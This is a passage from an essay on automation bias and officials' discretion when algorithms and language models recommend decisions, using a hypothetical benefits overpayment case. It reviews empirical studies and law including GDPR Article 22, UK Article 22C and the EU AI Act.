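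*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced automation bias to limited attention and found that people skip checks most when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make their output seem more credible.

In McCann's dog adoption example, the employee exercises discretion because she reads the rest of the form before following the recommendation. McCann warns that this can fail if the agency demands more decisions than staff can make without the tool. An official who needs 18 minutes to read an overpayment file properly can decide 25 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the office sets a target of 50, she has nine minutes for each. She is still free to waive any debt, but the target may "compel or induce" her to decide against her own opinion, or leave her no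 time to form one. Such targets are realistic, since *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* attributes the spread of language models in public agencies partly to the wish to do more with fewer resources.

Paperwork can also discourage an official from departing from a recommendation. If agreeing takes one click and departing takes a 15-minute memorandum, an official with nine minutes for each file falls behind with every departure. Supervisors can discourage departures further by overruling them. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of the American immigration detention program, reports that officers overrode the risk assessment's recommendations only slightly more often after it stopped recommending release in June 2017. Supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers who did release someone.

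Fear of blame also affects how officials respond to a recommendation. In Kentucky, bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed their decisions even when the underlying prediction stayed the same. Albright estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on a program's advice takes less of the blame if the release goes wrong. In the benefits office, this could help claimants if the program recommended waivers, because an official who was nervous about giving up public money could point to the recommendation. But if the program recommended recovering the money, she could use that to justify not thinking about the sister.

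Officials can also follow the recommendations they like and resist the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommended sentences that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Officials who do this are still exercising judgment, but it may have little to do with the standard they are supposed to apply.

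*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decision-making, concludes that decision aids have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's larger estimate is compatible with this because it concerns marginal cases. But an official's judgment matters most in those cases, so a small average effect is only limited reassurance.

### Caseworkers and judges who use language models

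More than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey in late 2025 had used generative AI in their work, though fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026).

In the clearest recent experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

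Without help, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised that by 27 percentage points. But on the questions used to test wrong suggestions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 38% to about 20%. Accuracy fell most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers had answered correctly. However, this comparison included only four easy questions.

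Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it was came to only 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. They also ignored a lot of good advice. Even those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% of hard questions right. An office that tells officials to "use judgment" about when to trust the program is therefore asking them to do something these caseworkers could not.

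The experiment provides limited evidence about discretion because the caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and every question had one correct answer under the program's rules. Someone who is unsure of a rule has good reason to defer to a reliable chatbot, but an official deciding whether recovery is unreasonable has no single correct answer to look up.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a much larger field experiment with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges. They randomly gave 1,197 of them access to JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and training on how to use it. Another 180 got access with only a general course on technology and law, and 182 got that course without access. Court districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases (about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure), and appeals per resolved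 case did not rise.

The chat logs provide better evidence about judgment. Nearly 60% of the judges' prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked for something closer to the decision itself, such as an assessment of the right outcome or an order written with little input from the judge. Training seems to have helped, because it shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions.

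Mehmood and colleagues measured quality through appeals and the judges' written opinions. A language model compared opinions that each judge wrote before and after the experiment, and it agreed with experienced lawyers about which was better roughly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. If anything, the opinions improved slightly. But an opinion can be well written even if the judge never weighed the case, and a litigant who cannot tell has less reason to appeal. The study therefore does not establish whether delegating judgment, as a fifth of the prompts did, caused any harm.

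In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, the judge Karin Schwartz (2026) calls a related danger "discretion flattening". A model may describe the facts and law correctly and recommend a lawful result, yet make that result look more inevitable than it is. The judge may fail to notice that the law leaves a choice, or may notice but still start from the model's answer instead of weighing the options afresh. Schwartz regards that weighing as the judging itself. The danger may increase as models improve, because they make fewer of the obvious errors that would make a judge suspicious. Schwartz cites three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which access to AI made people more confident, even after it had given them wrong advice.

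Schwartz considers the objection that a forceful brief can narrow a judge's view as easily as a machine's recommendation can, and replies that people often trust the same reasoning more when it comes from a machine. The Los Angeles caseworkers ignored many correct suggestions, which makes that reply less certain. A stronger answer may be that a brief comes from one side and the other side can respond. If 50 officials use the same model, they all receive the same framing, and the claimant never sees it and so can't respond to it.

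Another judge, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), points out in *Invisible judgments* that every ruling rests on "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions, which badly designed AI can hide. For example, a summary that begins "The claimant has €1,150 in savings and could repay €200 a month" turns the question of reasonableness into one about ability to pay. An official could accept the whole summary and never ask what the claimant did when she noticed the error.

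### Overrides in bail and child welfare cases

Most of the older research concerns risk scores. In one large American city, bail judges receive a score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and may override the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether the overrides made decisions more accurate.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge's preference for releasing more people would not count for or against them. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how many of those people missed court or were arrested again, and how many would have done so if the 70% the algorithm rated safest had been released instead. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers estimated it from defendants released by other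 judges, which they could do because the court assigned cases almost at random.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm and seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

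Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so the rate could not distinguish them. For example, suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 overpayment cases wrong, and two offices each override it 50 times. Office A overrides the 50 mistakes, while Office B picks files at random.

| | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
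| Office B (on average) | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

Both offices would report an override rate of 5%, although Office B has nearly doubled the number of mistakes. A very low rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the program is excellent or that nobody is reading the files.

The bail study also measures prediction rather than the weighing of a standard, because these judges may lawfully consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. If the benefits office similarly scored its officials on whether claimants eventually repaid, an official who correctly applied the statute by waiving the debt because of the sister's illness would look mistaken whenever the claimant could have paid.

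De-Arteaga and colleagues reached a more encouraging result. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff who answer calls about possible child abuse a tool that scored each family from 1 to 20. Staff decided which calls to investigate. For the highest-risk cases, the tool displayed "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. A technical fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores, creating an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately.

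The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They also investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly marked because of the fault. So they resisted some wrong recommendations, even though they needed approval to depart from a recommendation but not to follow it. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except in the top group.

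"True score" here means the score the algorithm would have produced with the right data, which is not the same as the right decision. But the later investigations provide some independent support. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions probably helped. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, so they did not depend on the data used to calculate the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. In the invented benefits office, an official whose screen shows only the program's fields would have no original records to check.

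A study of college advisers comes closer to the kind of judgment the claimant needs. At Georgia State University, five advisers combined computer alerts about struggling students with regular meetings. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,269 of these meetings, from a trial with 1,037 students. It tested whether the advice an adviser gave was related to how a student later did, after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. For example, an adviser might refer only one of two students with the same records to career counselling. If that choice is related to who stays enrolled, the adviser probably knew something that was not in the records.

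Five kinds of advice passed the test, and they made up about two-thirds of the advice given. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that students had told them about in meetings. Passing the test is necessary for expert judgment but does not prove it, because a statistical link does not show that the advice helped. Of the eleven institutions in the trial, only Georgia State showed significant benefits. Still, the study suggests that an official can add something to a program's output by talking to the person concerned.

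### Green's criticism of human oversight rules

Laws often assume that an official will catch a program's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while others require "meaningful" human review. Green found that policymakers seldom cited evidence that such oversight works, and that most research suggested people could not reliably do what the policies expected.

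Green also objects that these rules make bad programs easier to adopt. An agency can buy a flawed tool, point to the official who has the final say, and blame her when something goes wrong. Her involvement may also help the agency gain public acceptance. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people tend to regard machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. The agency therefore has a reason to keep an official's name on the letter whether or not she contributes anything.

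Green proposes that before using a program, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review that justification, and the agency could not use the program without approval. This proposal seems right even if one is less pessimistic than Green about officials. The child welfare workers and the college advisers did add something, but they worked under conditions that an agency cannot assume it has.

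For a standard, the evidence would have to come from a different test than a comparison with outcomes. The benefits office could ask a panel of experienced officials and tribunal members to pick 100 past cases in which they all agree that recovery would be unreasonable. It could then give those files to other officials, half of whom would also see a recommendation to recover the debt. If officials waive 80 of the debts without the recommendation and 45 with it, the recommendation is stopping them from weighing the circumstances of each case. The panel's agreement does not prove that its answer is right, but it is a better benchmark than repayment.

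### Changing the screen and the working day

The office could require the official to record a first view before she sees the program's recommendation. She would read the claimant's letter, write "waive, she reported the error twice", and only then see "Recover, 97%". The evidence for this is indirect, because the Los Angeles experiment didn't test that order. With help, the caseworkers often got easy questions wrong that they would have answered correctly alone, and recording a first view would at least have preserved those correct answers. But they were also wrong half the time without help, so an official who stuck to her first view could do harm too. The office can limit that risk by showing the program's calculation of the debt from the start and hiding only its assessment of reasonableness until she has recorded her view.

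Managers can also learn much more from a recorded first view than from an override rate. Suppose an official's first view differs from the recommendation in 80 of 1,000 files, and she changes her mind in 60 of those 80. The override rate is 2%, which looks like near-perfect agreement. With the record, a colleague can find the 60 files in which she gave up her own view and check whether she learned something from the recommendation or just got tired of disagreeing with it.

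An office could also show officials an estimate of whether the claimant can repay but no recommendation, since the Kentucky judges responded to the recommendation separately from the prediction. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) calls for more human control where nobody knows all the relevant facts in advance or where a decision balances competing values, both of which are true of the overpayment clause.

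A language model could also set out the best case for recovery and the best case for waiver. This would answer part of Schwartz's worry, because the official would see that the law leaves something to decide. But a model can argue fluently even for a weak position, so presenting both sides might make an easy case look balanced. Both arguments would also omit the sister if the file did. Each argument should therefore link to the document it relies on, and the screen should also list the questions nobody has asked the claimant. Gosciak and colleagues similarly suggest adding verbatim policy citations so that caseworkers can check a suggestion, and are studying whether this improves accuracy.

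An office that requires reasons should require them whether the official follows the recommendation or departs from it. She would have to write why recovery is reasonable for this claimant, in about as many words as she would need to explain a waiver, so agreeing would no longer be less work. This won't guarantee that she thinks about the case, especially if a language model drafts the reasons, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that people who have to account for their decisions show less automation bias.

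How independently officials judge probably depends partly on what they have to account for. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made it safer for judges to agree with the recommendations without improving their decisions. A supervisor may encourage officials to weigh the evidence by asking "What did you make of the letter?", while asking only "Why did you ignore the program?" discourages it.

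McCann argues that an agency should not make a tool compulsory for discretionary decisions unless the legislature has directed it to. He draws on Canadian cases about tribunals that wanted their members to decide consistently. A tribunal may let members discuss a difficult case with colleagues, but it may not force them to, and the members who heard the case must remain free to decide it. By the same reasoning, an official should be free not to use the tool.

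That freedom means little if her target assumes that she uses the program. The office should base the target on how long officials take without it, and treat any time saved as a bonus. Officials may also use the tool less over time. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, use of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. In Pakistan, judges with access to JudgeGPT but no specific training used it far less than trained judges did. An optional tool will therefore save less money than the vendor estimates, unless the agency spends some of the savings on training.

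Officials can also lose the skill of deciding alone. The Allegheny County workers had learned their job before they started using the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would be as good at correcting its mistakes. The benefits office could have new officials decide without recommendations for their first six months. It could also withhold the recommendation from all officials in a random tenth of the 6,000 files.

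Deciding those 600 files would keep officials in practice and show how much the program influences them. If officials waived 12% of debts without a recommendation and 7% with one, the recommendation would be changing decisions in about one file in 20. The office could make this comparison without knowing which decisions were right. The comparison wouldn't show which rate is better, but it would show the office where to investigate.

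### Chinese warnings about unusual judgments

In some Chinese courts, the judge proposes an outcome first, and the system issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposal departs significantly from past cases. Chesterman, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, traces these warnings to a campaign for more consistent judgments. Courts had previously relied on review by a judge's superiors, but that proved impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who had heard the case. The software also shows judges similar cases before they decide. A district of Suzhou has gone further and tried a "one-click" process that drafts summary judgments, including the grounds and sentence.

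Consistency is a good reason for such warnings, and McCann notes that Canadian law accepts it as a legitimate aim for tribunals. In Harris County, different magistrates often decided similar bail cases differently, and a defendant can reasonably object if his liberty depends on who is sitting that day. A warning can alert a judge to a precedent she missed or a factor she has weighed much more heavily than her colleagues do. Because it arrives after she has formed a view, it should also distort her reading of the facts less than a recommendation at the start would.

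The difficulty is that a decision may be unusual because the case is unusual. If the official waives the overpaid claimant's debt, such a system might show her that colleagues recovered the money in 990 of 1,000 similar files. That would be true, but the files would be similar only in income, savings, household and the cause of the error. Since recovery is the usual result, a system that looks for rare outcomes will also flag nearly every waiver and hardly any demands for repayment, even plainly unreasonable ones.

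Warnings can also change the records they rely on. Suppose that, without warnings, officials would waive ten of every 100 debts of a certain kind. If each waiver triggers a warning and officials back down in half the cases, the files will record only five waivers. A program later trained on those files will treat waivers as half as common as before, although officials' views of what is reasonable haven't changed. If the usual practice is itself wrong, warnings help keep it in place. When the Dutch tax administration was reclaiming whole childcare allowances over small shortfalls, an official who reduced a demand in proportion would have been departing from the usual practice.

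Weak discretion allows some lawful variation, since two conscientious sergeants in Dworkin's example may pick different men. A warning system that respected this would show the official the earlier cases, with their reasons, and prompt her to explain how the current case differs. In the overpaid claimant's case, she could do so in a sentence. The system would also flag demands that did not address something the claimant had written, even if such demands were common.

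The Canadian rules on tribunal discussions forbid taking attendance or minutes at the meetings, so that members don't feel watched. Similarly, an official's manager should see how often warnings change decisions across the office, but not which official ignored which warning. If managers could see that, officials would again face the pressure from superiors that the software was meant to replace.

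## Review, reasons and the right to human intervention

Suppose none of these precautions worked, and the overpaid claimant has received a letter demanding €2,400. General public law can help her regardless of how the office reached its decision. Data protection law may also entitle her to have a person look at the case, but usually only if no one has already done so. Her rights therefore depend partly on what the official did, which she can't tell from the letter.

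### When following a program is fettering

An official who treats a policy or a program's output as binding fetters her discretion, because she has not exercised it. Canadian courts now treat fettering as one way a decision can be unreasonable, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Vavilov* (2019). McCann collects the main Canadian cases, which concern guidelines and pressure from colleagues, and applies them to algorithms.

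*Stemijon Investments* (2011) comes closest to the overpayment case. Taxpayers had been late in filing forms about foreign property and asked the minister to waive the penalties. The statute did not limit the reasons for a waiver, but the minister's decision letter covered only the situations listed in a departmental circular. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the minister had fettered the discretion, since a policy cannot cut it down "in a binding way". It still refused to send the case back, because nothing in the taxpayers' evidence could have justified a waiver. The office's €1,000 threshold has the same defect as the circular, but the overpaid claimant has evidence that could justify a waiver.

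Guidelines are lawful if officials can depart from them. In *Thamotharem* (2007), the same court upheld a guideline on the order of questioning at refugee hearings because tribunal members were free to use a different order. In the *Canadian Association of Refugee Lawyers* case (2020), it upheld guides that members had to either follow in similar cases or explain why they had not. McCann cites that judgment as authority that decision-makers must form their own opinion on the particular facts. An office could therefore probably tell officials to follow the program or give reasons for departing from it, as long as they are really free to depart.

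An official may also agree with a recommendation. In *Muliadi* (1986), a visa officer turned down an entrepreneur after provincial officials had judged his business plan unfavourably. The officer was entitled to take information from them, but "it remained his duty to decide the matter". Similarly, an official may read "Recover, 97%", consider the claimant's letter and agree that the claimant should repay, but the official fetters her discretion if she simply takes the 97% as the answer. The court in *Muliadi* also held that the officer should have told the applicant about the unfavourable assessment and let him reply. If a court applied that requirement to software, the claimant could see the recommendation and point out that it left out her telephone calls.

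In *Tremblay* (1992), two members of a Quebec welfare tribunal had drafted a decision in a claimant's favour, but one changed sides after a plenary meeting of the tribunal. The Supreme Court of Canada objected to a system that sought a consensus "by persons not responsible for deciding the case". A predictive model trained on past decisions also brings in the views of people who never heard the claimant, so the official must remain free to reject its output.

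In the English case *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy as long as the ministry was willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. Nobody at the benefits office listens before the program applies its €1,000 threshold. The ministry also had a wide power to give or withhold grants, while the office has less freedom because it must apply the standard in the statute.

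Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, suggests that an authority with a discretionary power may act unlawfully if it adopts a system that the person holding the power does not oversee. Its use could be lawful if an official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The last condition is hard to meet when a rule uses a word like "unreasonable", because the relevant data may not be in the file.

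Sales also warns against treating consistency as a flaw. The UK Supreme Court has held that a person can sometimes insist that the state follow its own policy for deciding applications. If the office had a policy of waiving debts it had caused when savings were below €1,000, a claimant with €900 could insist that it follow that policy. A claimant with €1,150 would have to rely on the office's legal duty to consider exceptions.

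### The duty to inquire

An official can keep an open mind and still know too little to decide. English law addresses this through the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 House of Lords case. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) explains the case and argues that the duty extends to AI.

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Some teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could finish in time, considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

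Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary, in making that order, had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable to go ahead, not whether the selection procedure was satisfactory. The secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

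The benefits office fails on both points. Its test report addressed whether the program matched its specification, but the question under the statute is whether recovery would be unreasonable. The office also did not ask the claimant about her circumstances, which the statute makes decisive.

She could still lose, because courts set a high threshold for intervening. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, the court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information.

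Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how far the official relies on the system. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the usual threshold is enough where AI contributes significantly, and suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing threshold is adequate, because if an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational.

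The two approaches could give different results in the overpayment case. Suppose the vendor had reported that the program agreed with officials in 97% of past files. Under the usual threshold, a judge might well accept that a reasonable office could be satisfied with that figure. A judge who reviewed the decision more closely could ask whether any test file contained facts that the program had no field for. A judge applying Huq's argument could ask the same question, but only if the judge accepted that the answer was central to whether recovery was unreasonable. The judge should accept this, because a program that can't receive the decisive facts is unsuitable however often it agrees with officials in other cases.

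Huq's test also depends on how much the official relied on the system, and an office being sued has a reason to understate this. Records of officials' first views, or of how often they waived debts without seeing a recommendation, would help a court check, but the claimant cannot produce them herself. Sales suggests that courts could require the authority to explain its system, and that reasonable inquiry could include examining the risk of bias.

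### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. A demand for repayment has a legal effect, so the main issue in the overpayment case is whether the decision is based solely on automated processing.

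Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists the three exceptions that allow an organisation to make such a decision: it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. With a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead. The GDPR requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not set the same minimum list for it. Whether the overpaid claimant can have a person look at her case therefore depends partly on which safeguards the law includes.

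Data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Article 22 still applies to an office if its official clicks "confirm" on every demand.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for banks and other businesses. SCHUFA could argue that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have to explain the decision, and it might not know how the score was calculated.

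A claimant could argue by analogy with the SCHUFA case that "Recover, 97%" was the real decision, even though an official signed the letter. The argument is plausible, but it is uncertain because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the benefits office runs its own program and can answer for both stages. The argument would be stronger if the office bought scores from a company that kept its method secret. Either way, she would need evidence of how strongly officials relied on the score.

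The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would change Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council would now negotiate with the other EU institutions. Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged.

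### Article 22C and the gap it leaves

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally permitted significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Under Article 22C, a person can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

As Samiul Huq points out, these safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. One reason for the limit is that someone whose case an official has already considered has less need of a right to human intervention. But an official can be meaningfully involved and still be heavily influenced by AI. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that automation bias matters most when an official works alongside an automated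 process, and Article 22C often excludes such decisions.

| How the office reached the demand | Do the Article 22C safeguards apply? | What else she could argue |
|---|---|---|
| A program issued it | Yes | The office fettered its discretion |
| An official clicked "confirm" without reading the file | Yes, if she can prove it | The office fettered its discretion |
| An official read the file but gave the 97% too much weight | Probably not | The office did not check whether the program was suitable |
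| An official carefully weighed a summary that left out the calls | Probably not | The office ignored relevant facts or failed to inquire |

The official in the last row was not careless, but the claimant is no better off than if a program had decided alone. She loses the specific right to be told about the decision and to make representations because a person considered her case, even though that person saw only an incomplete version of it.

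Organisations also have to classify their own decisions, and may get it wrong. An organisation that wrongly thinks its staff make the decisions has no reason to offer the safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the regulator's conclusion that many employers who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, and that many did not realise it.

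UK law requires organisations to consider how far they used profiling when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, London's local government innovation body, describes profiling as, strictly speaking, the stage before a decision. The requirement should make it harder to claim that an official who merely approves a risk score was meaningfully involved, but it doesn't help when the official is given a misleading summary with no score.

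In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that the committee wanted the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee calls the law "patchy and confused" and asks for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

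Parliament could close much of the gap by giving people the right to information, to make representations and to contest the result whenever AI materially influences a significant decision. These rights needn't apply to every file, even if officials soon use AI in nearly all of them, because a search tool that finds a letter doesn't influence the result in the way a recommendation does. If the line were hard to draw, it would still be better to tell a few people about a harmless search tool than to leave the claimant unaware of the 97%.

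The stricter rules for sensitive data also give offices a reason not to collect facts that may matter to a decision. The UK's general permission for automated decisions does not cover those that use special categories of data, such as health data. A claimant's illness may be the reason that recovering money from them would be unreasonable, but an office that wants to stay within the general permission has a reason not to ask about it. If the office doesn't ask, the program can't take the illness into account.

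### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so the list would cover a trained model that recommends recovering €2,400.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

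EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council had approved the amendment that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 will therefore apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects an official's ability to disagree with the system but does not ensure that she weighs the case. An official with nine minutes for each file could be well trained and have a prominent "reject" button, and still never read the applicant's letter. The requirement that oversight be effective gives regulators an argument against a nine-minute target, but the Act does not say how long an official should take or what she should read.

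The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Article 14 would therefore not cover the €1,000 threshold, but Article 22 of the GDPR would, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

Article 86 may be more useful to the claimant. If a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects her, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can do so even if an official made the decision, so the article covers some cases that the safeguards in data protection law miss.

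### Reform in Australia

Whether a program's output is legally a decision has been a difficult question in Australian law. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then said he still owed interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter contained no decision to cancel the interest because nobody had mentally reached one. The dissenting judge thought the law should take account of how agencies now make decisions.

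Under the majority's reasoning, a person may have trouble relying on a favourable automated letter or challenging an unfavourable one. Australia's social security legislation avoids this by treating a program's decision as the responsible official's. Sales raises the same question for Britain, where civil servants can often decide in a minister's name but courts cannot assume that a program can. Treating a program's output as a decision opens it to review but does not show that anyone exercised the discretion.

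After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government. Affected people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals and began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

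A narrower reform to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require agencies and many businesses to describe certain uses of automation in their privacy policies. If they use programs in decisions that could significantly affect people, they must list the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty covers decisions that programs make alone and those where a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. It therefore includes a good deal of decision support, which the UK safeguards leave out.

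But a privacy policy is general, so the benefits office could comply by stating that it uses income and savings data to help decide on overpayments. The claimant would learn that a program was probably involved, but not that the threshold was €1,000 or that her telephone calls might change the result. She would learn much more from published business rules, which the Royal Commission recommended.

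### How the claimant could challenge the demand

The claimant first needs to know what went wrong. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although statute or fairness may require them. Under the GDPR, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo explains that an organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the matter to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

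The court also suggested that it may be enough to explain how the result would have changed with different personal data. The office could tell the claimant that the program would have waived the debt if her savings had been below €1,000. That explanation is clear and accurate, and would help her lawyer show that the office had replaced the statutory standard with a threshold. But it might also lead her to believe that only her savings matter. The office also needs to tell her that the statutory test is whether recovery is unreasonable, which facts it considered, and that she can add others.

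The office may try to supply reasons afterwards. Sales notes that courts resist new reasons from officials who should have given them at the time, and thinks the same concern should apply to automated decisions. He would allow some flexibility where a program cannot readily give reasons immediately. For the overpayment, the office could fairly explain the €2,400 calculation later, since the arithmetic hasn't changed. But if nobody considered whether recovery was reasonable before the letter went out, explaining later why it was reasonable amounts to a new decision, and the office should consider her evidence when making it.

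She can then ask for a review. The reviewer must have the authority to waive the debt and should not have a target that depends on confirming demands. Only running the program again will produce the same €1,150 and the same cause of error. The reviewer should read her account before seeing the original recommendation, and ask for the telephone log if it is not in the file.

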